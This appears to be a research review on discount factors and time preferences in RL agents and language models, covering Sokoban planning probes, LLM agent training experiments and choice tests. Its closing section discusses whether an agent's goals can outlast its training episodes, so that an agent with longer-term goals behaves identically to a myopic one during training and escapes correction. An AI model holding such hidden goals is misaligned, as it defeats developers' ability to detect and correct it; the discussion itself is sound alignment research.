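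In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network, mostly with the original settings, and studied its internals. They used γ = 0.97, a discount horizon of 33 steps, and cut off each training episode after a random number of steps between 91 and 120. The agent received +1 for putting a box on a target, +10 for finishing the level, and −0.1 for each step.

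To read the network's plan, researchers trained probes, which are linear formulas that predict something from a network's internal activity. The most useful probe used the activity associated with one square of the grid to predict which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box from that square. The predictions for all the squares form a map of future pushes. They were at least 90% accurate for pushes 50 steps away.

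A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the network's activity. They made the smallest change that would raise the probe's output for a different direction to a chosen level, and watched whether the agent pushed the box that way. It did so in 49% of cases. The agent tended not to follow edits that would have got a box stuck. The figure rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar plan in an agent of this type at about the same time and altered it on 200 handmade levels. The two papers share an author, and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their probes partly from the other paper's, so the findings aren't fully independent.

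Researchers disagree about how the network forms its plan. Bush and colleagues suggest it searches in both directions, from the boxes and from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compares complete plans by value, though they have low confidence in this result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since reverse-engineered much of how the network stores and extends the plan.

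Training with γ = 0.97 gave the agent an incentive to plan 50 steps ahead, even though that is beyond its discount horizon. At that distance, the reward of 10 for finishing is still worth 2.2, more than the immediate reward for placing a box.

### Short-sighted moves that extra thinking removes

In Sokoban levels that the network could solve only with extra thinking time, it normally pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could make the rest of the level impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six thinking steps at the start, during which the network updated its memory but the agent couldn't move. This removed the mistake and raised the overall success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. Guez and colleagues had earlier found a gain of about 5%. The plan that the probes read from the network also became longer and more accurate during these steps.

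This closely matches one of the comparisons that Gabaix and Laibson's model suggests, in which an agent with poor foresight waits more often when it can think for longer. The parameters and the training discount stayed the same, so impatience doesn't explain why the greedy moves disappeared. The moves were also mistakes at γ = 0.97, because waiting four steps to place a box lowers the discounted return by only about half a point, including the step penalty, and the discounted value of finishing a typical level is much larger.

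The agent also learned to make time to think. It often walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1. Its plan improved about 60% faster per step while it circled than at comparable moments in other levels. Giving it six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, the agents replaced many of the circling steps with waiting. This behavior gives up a little immediate reward for later reward, as one would expect from an agent trained at γ = 0.97.

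Giving the network more thinking steps doesn't always help. Its success rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps, and it solved one level with up to 16 but failed it with 32 or more.

### Larger levels and changed environments

The original network accepts only 10 × 10 grids because its final layers take a fixed number of inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that predict the next move and work on a grid of any size, leaving the planning part of the network unchanged. They allowed 1,000 steps per level, more than eight times the longest training episode. The modified agent solved 64 of the 484 levels (13%) that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. It solved only 45% of the levels from the same collections that fitted the original grid, so part of the difficulty came from unfamiliar puzzles rather than size. The largest levels it solved had three to four times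 the area of those in training.

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers built simple levels in which the agent pushes boxes along a zigzag corridor. The agent solved every level up to 15 × 15 and failed at 16 × 16 and beyond, regardless of how long it could think. In the larger levels, it got boxes through some of the lanes but couldn't find the rest of the path. An agent that handles moderately longer tasks can therefore fail abruptly when they get longer still, even if each part looks familiar.

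The theory of Myers and colleagues has a similar limit. Their proof covers new *pairs* of places, but only within territory where the agent already handles short trips. It doesn't cover a newly built room or a change in how the environment works. If somebody locks the door between the hallway and the kitchen after training ends, the robot's stored distance between them is still 6 steps, so it heads for the door. A quasimetric network can even spread the mistake, because the consistency that lets it combine short distances into long ones also makes the outdated distance limit its estimates for every longer trip that could pass through the door.

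Extra objects can have a comparable effect without making the task longer. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, one method succeeded 76% of the time when trained and tested with a single cube, but only 18% of the time when it trained with three cubes and had to move just one of them.

### Ability to reach a goal and preference for it

Agents can complete tasks much longer than those in training, and a low γ or short training episodes don't reliably prevent this. This competence doesn't show that the agents value later rewards more than their training discount implies. A goal-conditioned agent is given its goal, so it never chooses between a near goal and a far one. In a deterministic environment, a patient agent and a very impatient one also both do best by taking the shortest path to the goal. A robot that crosses a maze in 100 steps therefore shows only that it gives the goal *some* weight.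 The same caution applies to language-model agents that run for more turns than they did in training.

A navigation task can reveal more about an agent's patience if the shorter route is risky. Suppose a shortcut takes 5 steps but works only half the time, with no second attempt, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The safe route is better only if γ exceeds about 0.955. An agent trained at γ = 0.9 that still takes the safe route may be more patient than its training discount suggests, but risk aversion would explain the choice equally well.

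A direct test would let the agent collect only one of two guaranteed rewards. An agent that discounts at γ = 0.97 and receives no per-step penalty should prefer a reward of 1 now to a reward of 10 that is more than about 75 steps away. If it could reliably reach the larger reward from 90 steps away and chose it over the smaller one, its choice would imply a discount factor above 0.974, higher than the 0.97 used in training. Tests of horizon generalization can help establish beforehand that the agent is able to reach the larger reward.

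## Language-model agents and the discount factor

The maze and puzzle agents were trained with γ values such as 0.9 and 0.97, but developers who train language models with reinforcement learning mostly don't discount future rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. The few experiments that have varied γ in language-model agents suggest that it can change how long they work on a task, but it is harder to establish whether this amounts to a time preference.

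### Why γ = 1 is standard

In the usual setup, a model receives a task, writes its response one token at a time and gets a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Every response ends, so the sum of rewards is finite without discounting. With only one reward, there are no earlier and later rewards to weigh against each other. A γ below 1 would just make the same correct answer worth less in a longer response.

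If each token counts as a step, even a γ very close to 1 would remove most of a distant reward's weight. At γ = 0.999, a reward 5,000 tokens away has a weight of 0.7%. At 0.99, a common choice for simulated robots, its weight would be close to zero.

The training algorithm often prevents developers from choosing γ. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one of the most widely used, samples several attempts at the same task and makes everything the model wrote in the better attempts more likely. An agent usually works in turns, each consisting of one model output, such as a call to a software tool, and the tool's reply. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain in *GEM* that developers commonly apply GRPO to such agents by treating the whole interaction as one action. This fixes γ at 1, because a single action has no later steps to discount.

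Developers who want less noise can lower λ, the second parameter in Schulman and colleagues' method, instead of γ. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) train search and tool-using agents with one final reward and γ = 1, but use λ to make credit fade from turn to turn. They also prove that, at γ = 1, an attempt has the same return whether the steps are tokens or turns. When γ is below 1, the choice of step greatly affects the return.

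Setting γ = 1 in language-model training is largely a technical convenience, like using a low γ in robotics. It doesn't show that developers want their agents to give weight to the distant future.

### What limits the horizon instead

At γ = 1, only the end of the episode limits which rewards count, and the cutoff is abrupt. Viewed from the first turn of a 50-turn episode, a reward on turn 50 has full weight, while a reward on turn 51 would have none. At γ = 0.98, which gives a discount horizon of 50 turns, both rewards would have a little over a third of their full weight if the episode continued past turn 50.

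Developers set part of this limit directly. In *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents operate simulated phone and computer applications and have at most 50 turns per task. They also have an overall limit of roughly 29,000 to 33,000 tokens, depending on the model, so an agent that used all 50 turns would average fewer than 700 tokens per turn.

The final check matters as much as the limits. In one task, the agent must move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. A program checks the settings when the agent finishes, so whether the user wakes up on time the next morning doesn't affect the reward. A check can also score an action by its expected consequences after the episode ends, as in one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

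The model also affects when the episode ends, because it can declare the task complete at any point. Yang and colleagues point out that in classic reinforcement learning the environment usually determines when an episode ends, whereas the length of a language model's response depends on the policy being trained. An agent may therefore learn to stop early or to continue, depending on which has led to reward.

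An uncertain limit on the length of a run can have the same effect as discounting, much like the random draws in Rathnam and colleagues' proof. If each turn has a 5% chance of ending the run without reward, an agent that doesn't discount has as much reason to hurry as one with γ = 0.95. Developers also penalize length directly. Yang and colleagues' ThinkPrune method gives no reward to any response above a token limit and tightens the limit over successive rounds of training.

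### The ProCredit experiment

Ma and colleagues ran the clearest test so far of how discounting affects a language-model agent. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks from AppWorld, the set of simulated applications that the alarm task comes from, and evaluated them mainly on 168 other tasks.

An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes every check. Their method, ProCredit, also reruns the checks after each turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the fraction passed, up to a total of 0.5. To assign credit, it compares whole attempts at the same task by their total score, and individual turns by the reward still to come. Only the comparison of turns uses the discount factor γ. The table gives the share of test tasks completed, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

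| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 | Gain without discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 68.5% ± 2.5 | 71.5% ± 0.5 | about 3 points |
| 9 billion | 68.2% ± 5.7 | 78.2% ± 2.6 | about 10 points |
| 35 billion | 65.1% ± 7.4 | 78.7% ± 0.9 | about 13 points |

For the smallest model, the gain is not much larger than the variation between runs. The gain is clearer for the two larger models, although their discounted runs varied widely. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with GiGPO, a second algorithm that used the same progress rewards. Removing the discount made no difference to the smallest model and raised completion by about 6 and 17 points in the larger ones.

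Discounted training also shortened the agents' attempts compared with GRPO, by 9% at 4 billion parameters and 20% at 9 billion. With γ = 1, attempts were about as long as with GRPO.

At γ = 0.95, a success 20 turns away is worth 0.36 and one 40 turns away is worth 0.13. If an agent completes the same task once in 20 turns and once in 40, the whole-attempt scores are equal and cancel out, so only the differences in credit between turns matter. Ignoring the progress rewards, the average credit over all 60 turns is 0.50, and any turn more than 13 turns before the end gets less than that. This applies to 26 of the 40 turns in the longer attempt but only 6 of the 20 in the shorter one. Training makes actions with below-average credit less likely, so it discourages most of the longer attempt even though that attempt succeeded. At γ = 1, all 60 turns get equal credit and training favours neither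 attempt.

Ma and colleagues call this a length tax. They prove that adding a turn that leaves the task's state unchanged reduces the value of all later rewards, as measured from any earlier turn, by a fraction 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces that value by 5%, whether the agent uses it to check its work or does nothing useful.

The training records are consistent with this. In 92–94% of the groups where every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit. When the researchers recalculated credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, that figure fell to 5–16%.

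### Whether brevity is a time preference

In *GEM*, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model learns whether the number is higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses, approaching the optimum, which Liu and colleagues give as about 5.6. An agent can reach that optimum only by halving the remaining range each time. Halving finds the same number sooner without giving anything up, so even a very patient agent would do it if it had any reason to hurry. The result is therefore weak evidence of how impatient the trained model is.

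The AppWorld agents are more informative because they gave up success for speed. An agent that really discounted at 0.95 per turn would do this too, because five extra turns of checking would reduce a success to 77% of its original value. The checking would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success from, say, 70% to more than 90%.

Ma and colleagues' results by task difficulty allow a rough estimate of how much success the agents traded for speed. On medium tasks, for example, the discounted 9-billion-parameter model saved 3.5 turns and kept 82% of its successes. Since 0.946³·⁵ is also about 0.82, the trade is worthwhile for an agent whose γ is below 0.946. The last column gives this break-even γ for each group of tasks, calculated from the average number of turns and the success rate.

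| Model and task difficulty | Turns at γ = 1 | Turns at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 1 | Success at γ = 0.95 | The shorter attempts are worth more if γ is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% | 0.997 |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% | 0.982 |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% | 0.973 |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% | 0.971 |
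| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% | 0.946 |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% | 0.908 |

The smaller model's behaviour fits a discount factor of 0.95, because all three of its trades are worthwhile at that value. The larger model's behaviour fits less well. On medium tasks its gains and losses roughly cancelled out, but on hard ones it saved seven turns and succeeded half as often, which is not worthwhile even at γ = 0.95. These figures are rough because the calculation treats every attempt as taking the average number of turns, and each setting had only three training runs.

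An agent with a general habit of finishing early might give up some success for speed on hard tasks, whereas one that weighed delay against success in each task would not. Another experiment by Ma and colleagues gives some support to the habit explanation. They applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt succeeded, which presumably came mostly from easier tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model still went from 31.2 turns to 28.1 on hard tasks, and its success rate there fell from 19.4% to 15.4%, though the 4-billion-parameter model barely changed.

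Length penalties can produce brevity without discounting. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) applied one to a 14-billion-parameter model that normally wrote out its reasoning before answering. After 10 training steps, the model no longer did so. According to Liu and colleagues, developers who use GRPO make agents efficient by adjusting the maximum number of turns. An observer couldn't tell from an agent's brevity alone which of these methods had caused it.

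Even if the AppWorld agents did acquire a preference, it may not be about time. Their γ counted turns, and a turn might take a second or a whole night. Suppose such an agent could get an answer through ten quick searches or through one calculation that runs until morning. If it had learned to save turns, it would choose the calculation and look very patient by the clock. A direct test would offer guaranteed rewards and vary the number of turns and the waiting time separately. (Choice tests usually ask models about delayed rewards in words, which is easier but further from how an agent behaves during a task.)

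### Training with three or four turns

In *ProCredit*, discounting had a large effect in tasks that took 15 to 35 turns. Shorter tasks give it less to work on. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve maths problems by writing and running code, with at most three turns per problem. They report the average score on two sets of maths problems for four values of γ:

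| γ | Average score | Weight of the final reward at the first of three turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 45.4% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 45.1% | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 46.9% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 46.2% | 1 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that γ = 0.9 best balances near and distant rewards. But the scores differ by less than two points and show no steady trend, and the comparison may not isolate γ. Their method also gives a failed attempt partial credit when its code resembles that of a successful one. On both sets of problems, the scores listed for γ = 1 are identical to those of a model trained with neither discounting nor partial credit. If these scores come from the same training run, the γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 models differ in partial credit as well as in γ. Among the models trained without partial credit, adding a discount lowered the average score from 46.2% to 45.3%. The apparent advantage of γ = 0.9 could therefore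 come from the partial credit.

Baronio and colleagues used a much lower discount factor, γ = 0.4, to train Kevin, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes kernels (small programs that run calculations on graphics processors). Kevin writes a kernel, receives feedback on whether it works and how fast it runs, and then tries to improve it. Each training attempt had four turns, but the discount horizon was only 1.7 turns. In testing, Kevin had up to eight turns.

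To compare different numbers of turns fairly, the researchers allowed every model 128 kernels per task, divided into many short attempts or fewer long ones. The table shows the average speed of the best kernel relative to a standard implementation, so 1 means equal speed. The single-turn model was trained to write kernels but not to revise them.

| Model | 128 attempts of 1 turn | 32 attempts of 4 turns | 16 attempts of 8 turns |
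| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kevin (four training turns, γ = 0.4) | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Same base model, single-turn training | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Base model without this training | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Kevin kept improving beyond the four turns it was trained on, and well beyond its discount horizon. At γ = 0.4, the reward for a kernel written on the eighth turn has a weight of 0.002 in the first turn's return. The other two models also improved with more turns, though by less, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on multi-turn training.

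Even a fully myopic agent has a reason to persist in this way, because each kernel gets its own score and revising the last attempt can earn more reward on the current turn. Repeating that eight times produces steady progress that looks like a long-term plan. AppWorld agents face a different problem, since they get most of their reward only if the whole task succeeds.

Baronio and colleagues also trained versions with γ = 0.8. When a turn's credit was the discounted sum of its own score and all later ones, γ = 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns. A version that counted only the highest discounted score, with γ = 0.8, did better over fewer turns. The setting with the shorter discount horizon did best in the longer test, the opposite of what one would expect if γ set the agent's planning horizon. They did not try γ = 1, so the experiment can't show whether discounting helped.

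In one of Kevin's attempts, a slowdown that could be mistaken for a deliberate sacrifice was probably an error. The first kernel was 1.06 times as fast as the standard implementation. On the third turn, Kevin reordered some loops and the speed fell to 0.61, but a second try at the same idea raised it to 1.19. Accepting the slowdown for the sake of the later gain would not have made sense at γ = 0.4, because a gain of 0.13 on every later turn adds up to less than 0.09 after discounting, while the immediate loss was 0.45.

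### Task length and persistence in deployed agents

By 2026, developers were deploying agents that work on a single assignment for hours. The best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model with a four-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model itself may take far less time, and the measure doesn't count its turns.

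METR's time horizon doesn't measure how an agent values later outcomes. METR gives each model a task, and the model, like the maze agents, never chooses between that task and a smaller, sooner reward. A low score could also reflect a habit of stopping early. The discounted AppWorld agents failed many of their hardest tasks by stopping early, so a test of task length alone would have made them look less capable.

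Reports of long-running agents have a similar limitation. OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-horizon models, for example, is evidence that they persist, but it doesn't isolate the cause. An agent might continue because it is following instructions to do so, because the surrounding software restarts it whenever it stops, or because its training rewarded only finished work. In each case, the agent could continue without valuing distant outcomes for their own sake.

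To find out how much γ contributes, developers would have to train otherwise identical agents at several values of γ and run them with the same instructions, software and limits. Ma and colleagues did this on a small scale with 50-turn tasks. A similar experiment on agents that work for hours would be expensive. To reveal a preference, it would also have to let the agents stop early for a smaller, certain reward.

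## Time preferences that language models show in choice tests

An easier way to look for a time preference is to ask a language model whether it would take a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later. Economists and psychologists call this an intertemporal choice and have long studied it in people. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether language models' answers are consistent enough to give a revealed discount, and about how patient the models look.

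### From choices to a discount curve

Suppose an experimenter asks a model to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum in a year, and repeats the question with different later sums. If the model takes the $1,000 whenever the later sum is below $1,250 and waits whenever it is above, its indifference point is $1,250, and a year's delay reduces the value of money to 1,000/1,250, or 80%, of its immediate value. Repeating the test with other delays gives more points on the model's discount curve. Answers often vary between repetitions, so researchers usually fit an S-shaped function to the share of "later" answers and take the sum at which it crosses 50% as the indifference point.

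Researchers then look for a formula that fits the points. An exponential curve gives a payment after delay d the weight γᵈ, so its value falls by the same fraction every month. A hyperbolic curve gives the payment the weight 1/(1 + kd), so its value falls quickly at first and more slowly later. A larger k means steeper discounting.

The difference matters when both payments lie in the future. Suppose somebody with k = 0.05 per month can have $100 on some date or $150 twelve months after that date:

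| Time until the $100 | Present value of the $100 | Present value of the $150 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100.00 | $93.75 | $100 |
| 4 months | $83.33 | $83.33 | Indifferent |
| 24 months | $45.45 | $53.57 | $150 |

Two years ahead, this person plans to wait for the $150, but they switch to the $100 once it is less than four months away. Someone with a constant γ would never switch, and would wait at every date if γ were above 0.967 per month.

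*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a direct test for preference reversals, in which a model chooses between the same pair of payments in the near future and in the distant future. Most curve-fitting studies instead set the sooner payment to today and infer any reversal from the shape of the discount curve. That shape doesn't show why a model discounts, because a patient agent with noisy forecasts can also produce a hyperbolic curve.

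### A hyperbolic curve for GPT-4o

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. They fitted hyperbolic and exponential discount curves to each model's indifference points. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely and the exponential curve fitted poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted better, and the exponential curve worse, for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.

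Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on future value. That weight depends on the steepness of the discount curve as well as its shape. If a hyperbolic curve and an exponential curve both start out falling at 5% a year, a payment 50 years away keeps 29% of its value on the hyperbolic curve and 8% on the exponential one. But a hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per year would leave 2%. The longest delay in the test was five years, so the fit provides little evidence about how the models value the distant future.

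### Implied interest rates

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They asked each model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain its choice. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions. They then estimated the annual interest rate that best reproduced each model's choices. A model with a rate of 5%, for example, would wait a year for $106 but not for $104.

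A reliability score measures how closely the choices match that single rate, with 1 for a perfect match. A model that answered at random, or always picked the first option, would score about 0.5, because half of its answers would be "later" at every amount. Fish and colleagues also tested competence by telling the model which interest rate the user wanted applied and counting how often it chose correctly.

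The implied rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.75, and newer models tended to score higher. The 15 models that took the competence test chose correctly at least 94% of the time. Six models were also tested with each of 36 user names added to the prompt. The names made little difference, but this is a weak test because a name has no bearing on the choice.

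GPT-5 had the highest reliability, 0.98, and an implied discount rate of 4.9%. That corresponds to a γ of about 0.95 per *year*, or a discount horizon of roughly 21 years.

Comparing annual discount rates across delays is another way to check the shape of the curve, because an exponential discounter has the same rate at every delay. The last two rows of the table contain calculated values for comparison with GPT-4o.

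| | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Hyperbola that matches GPT-4o at 1 month | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| 5.5% interest plus a fixed 60 cents for waiting at all | 12.6% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |

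GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus come close to exponential discounting. GPT-4o's discount rate halves between delays of one month and six months and then levels off, whereas a simple hyperbola would fall much more gradually. A small fixed cost of waiting fits GPT-4o's rates better. Fish and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation as an alternative to the hyperbolic discounting that Mazeika and colleagues propose. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month partly because the extra $5 wasn't worth the user's effort of keeping track of the payment.

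The two studies therefore found different shapes for GPT-4o's curve, although they used different sums and wording. A reversal test might not show which shape is right, because a fixed cost of waiting can also produce reversals. Once both payments lie in the future, that cost applies to both and no longer favours the sooner one.

### Models without a regular curve

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, most of them with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A typical question offers $11 today or $25 in seven days. They estimated how the chance that a model waits depends on the delay and on the premium, which is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one. We expect a model to wait less often as the delay grows and more often as the premium grows.

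Most of the models did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for longer delays, even when it reasoned before answering. Qwen3-8B came closest to the expected pattern, but it required different premiums with reasoning on than with reasoning off. Qwen3-4B's problem seems specific to time, because with reasoning on, it almost always picked the option worth more on average when choosing between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds.

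The choice of questions may explain part of the irregularity. The smallest premium is about 2% ($55 instead of $54), most premiums are far larger, and no delay exceeds 180 days. A model with an implied interest rate of 5% a year would wait in nearly every case. A few stray answers could then determine the fitted slopes and make a patient model look irregular.

This can't explain a second failure, which Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the 4-billion-parameter model that answers without reasoning first. They offered it a choice between $20,000 in six months and a payment of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, and gave a date by which the outcome would count. When that date was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive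 in time, so a model with any time preference should have chosen it. Instead, the model chose the ten-year payment 47–53% of the time. Its answers depended on the order of the options, and the size of the later payment made almost no difference.

Without a deadline, the same model kept its preference when Rios-Sialer and colleagues swapped the options. A model can thus answer simple questions about money and time consistently and still fail to use a deadline that determines the right choice. They also ran the deadline test on 29 other models. Only frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose a payment that could arrive by the deadline in 95–100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

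Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a standard 27-choice questionnaire that estimates k per day. The models' values were below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the human value of about 0.013. At the human value, $100 in 30 days is worth $72 today, compared with $88 to $95 at the models' values. The models look more patient than people but less patient than GPT-5 in *EconEvals*, whose implied rate would make the same payment worth $99.60. Letting the models write out their reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

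### Why the studies disagree

Mazeika and colleagues excluded models from their main analysis whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve. Their result therefore describes the shape of the curve in models that have one, but not how common such models are. The same filter would probably remove most of the models Tak and colleagues tested, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

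Capability probably explains much of the remaining difference, because the irregular choices come mainly from small open models and the high reliability scores come from large commercial ones. The evidence suggests that recent frontier models choose fairly consistently, at least in plain questions about money.

The studies conflict more seriously over how steeply models discount. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolas to choices involving up to $1,000 and delays of one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people. Those models were older than the ones in the 2026 studies, but newer models don't always discount less steeply. The implied discount rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview is 11.3%, about twice the 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

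A fitted discount rate can also mislead, because the fitting procedure returns one even when a model makes no trade-off between amount and delay. According to *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5 chose the earlier payment, and the amount affected its choice only when both payments arrived at the same time. A model that chooses this way would never wait for a larger sum. The estimated rate also depended on the language of the prompt. Its 95% confidence interval was 1.72 to 1.95 for languages with weak grammatical marking of the future and 1.95 to 2.21 for languages with strong marking. The model and its training were the same in both cases, so a difference in the training discount factor γ can't be the cause.

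### Changing the choice from inside the network

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the preference directly through activation steering. They trained a probe to distinguish short-term from long-term answers using the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They then used the probe to construct a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers. Adding the vector to the activity of one layer while the model was running shifted its choices toward the long-term option, and subtracting it shifted them toward the short-term one.

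At the most effective setting, steering multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 77%. Strengthening the vector beyond that made the model's writing worse. Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22, but the probe was most accurate (99.2%) in layer 26, so the layer where a preference is easiest to detect is not necessarily the best place to change it.

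When the model wrote freely, the steering vector moved its advice from urgent fixes towards long-term strategy. Steering leaves the parameters fixed, so a model with a single training history can show quite different time preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model. The vector might make long-term language more likely without changing how the model weighs later outcomes. A stronger test would vary the sums and delays under steering and check whether the indifference points move in a regular way.

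### What a choice about money says about γ

If a language model adopted its training discount as its time preference, training at γ = 1 would make it wait for any larger sum, even $100.10 in a month over $100 now. The models in *EconEvals* often turned such offers down. Training episodes also end long before a payment a year away could arrive, so a rate of 5% a year has no counterpart in the training discount. That rate must come from another source, such as the text the models learned from, the prompt or the feedback that shaped their answers.

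*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gives an example suggesting that a model's time preferences may come from its training text. A model chose 17 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but switched to the 20 cents when the earlier amount fell to 16 cents. Asked why, it described the switch as a common pattern in people's choices and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its choice, but this model had evidently learned how people answer such questions.

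Interest rates could also explain these preferences. Someone who can earn 5% on savings should prefer $100 now to $104 in a year, however patient they are, because they could invest the $100 and have $105. *LLM economicus?* notes that a rational discount rate for money depends on interest rates. Since Fish and colleagues ask the model to choose for a user, a rate of about 5% may be sensible financial advice. These tests are therefore evidence that γ is not the only source of the time preferences that models express, but they are weaker evidence about how much a model values later outcomes in its own work.

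Fish and colleagues leave open how far the interest rates implied by models' choices apply in other contexts. Results from another of their tests, on how models trade efficiency against equality, agreed with independent measurements of political bias, so a simple choice test can sometimes predict behaviour elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues found that, when answering open-ended questions, the largest models named the option they rated highest a little over 60% of the time. Since even these two kinds of answer match only loosely, a choice about money may be a poor guide to what an agent does over hundreds of steps.

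Ma and colleagues trained AppWorld agents with γ = 0.95 and with γ = 1. Researchers could ask both versions, and the model from before this training, the same questions about money, and measure how readily each gives up success to finish a task early. If discounting made the agent impatient in general, the version trained at 0.95 should demand more interest for waiting and also stop tasks sooner. If it only taught the agent to use fewer turns, the two versions should answer the money questions in about the same way.

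## Whether an agent's goals can outlast its training episodes

Rewards that arrive after an episode ends don't count in its return, whatever the value of γ, but the trained agent's goals may still extend past the episode. Training can only correct what an agent does during episodes, and an agent with longer-term goals may behave exactly like one without them during that time.

### Carrying a discount factor past the boundary

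An early version of this argument appeared in the comments on Wei Dai's 2019 AI Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The post is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Ideally, an oracle would try to be accurate in the current episode and ignore later ones, and the commenters discussed whether training would produce such a system.

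One commenter, Ofer, described an algorithm that keeps a model's parameters after every successful episode and randomises them after every failure. Each update depends only on the episode that just ended. But a model that helps its own future episodes succeed will keep its parameters longer, so after a very long run we should expect to find a model of that kind.

Dai replied that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, should work differently. It makes many small changes to a network's parameters, each reducing the error in the current episode, so it should move away from parameters that lead to more error now but less later. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thought agents with longer-term goals might emerge anyway, because they may be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai doubted this, arguing that a network probably has parameters that control how farsighted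 it is, and that gradient descent would keep adjusting them until the agent was fully myopic.

Hubinger answered that in reinforcement learning γ applies from step to step within an episode, and that no discount factor applies between episodes. If an agent's actions can affect later episodes, as they can in the real world, he expected it to keep using something like its discount factor past the artificial boundary. Dai said he had been thinking of oracles trained by supervised learning, and asked why developers couldn't also set the discount factor within episodes to zero. (The experiments with the prisoner's dilemma later showed that this isn't always enough.)

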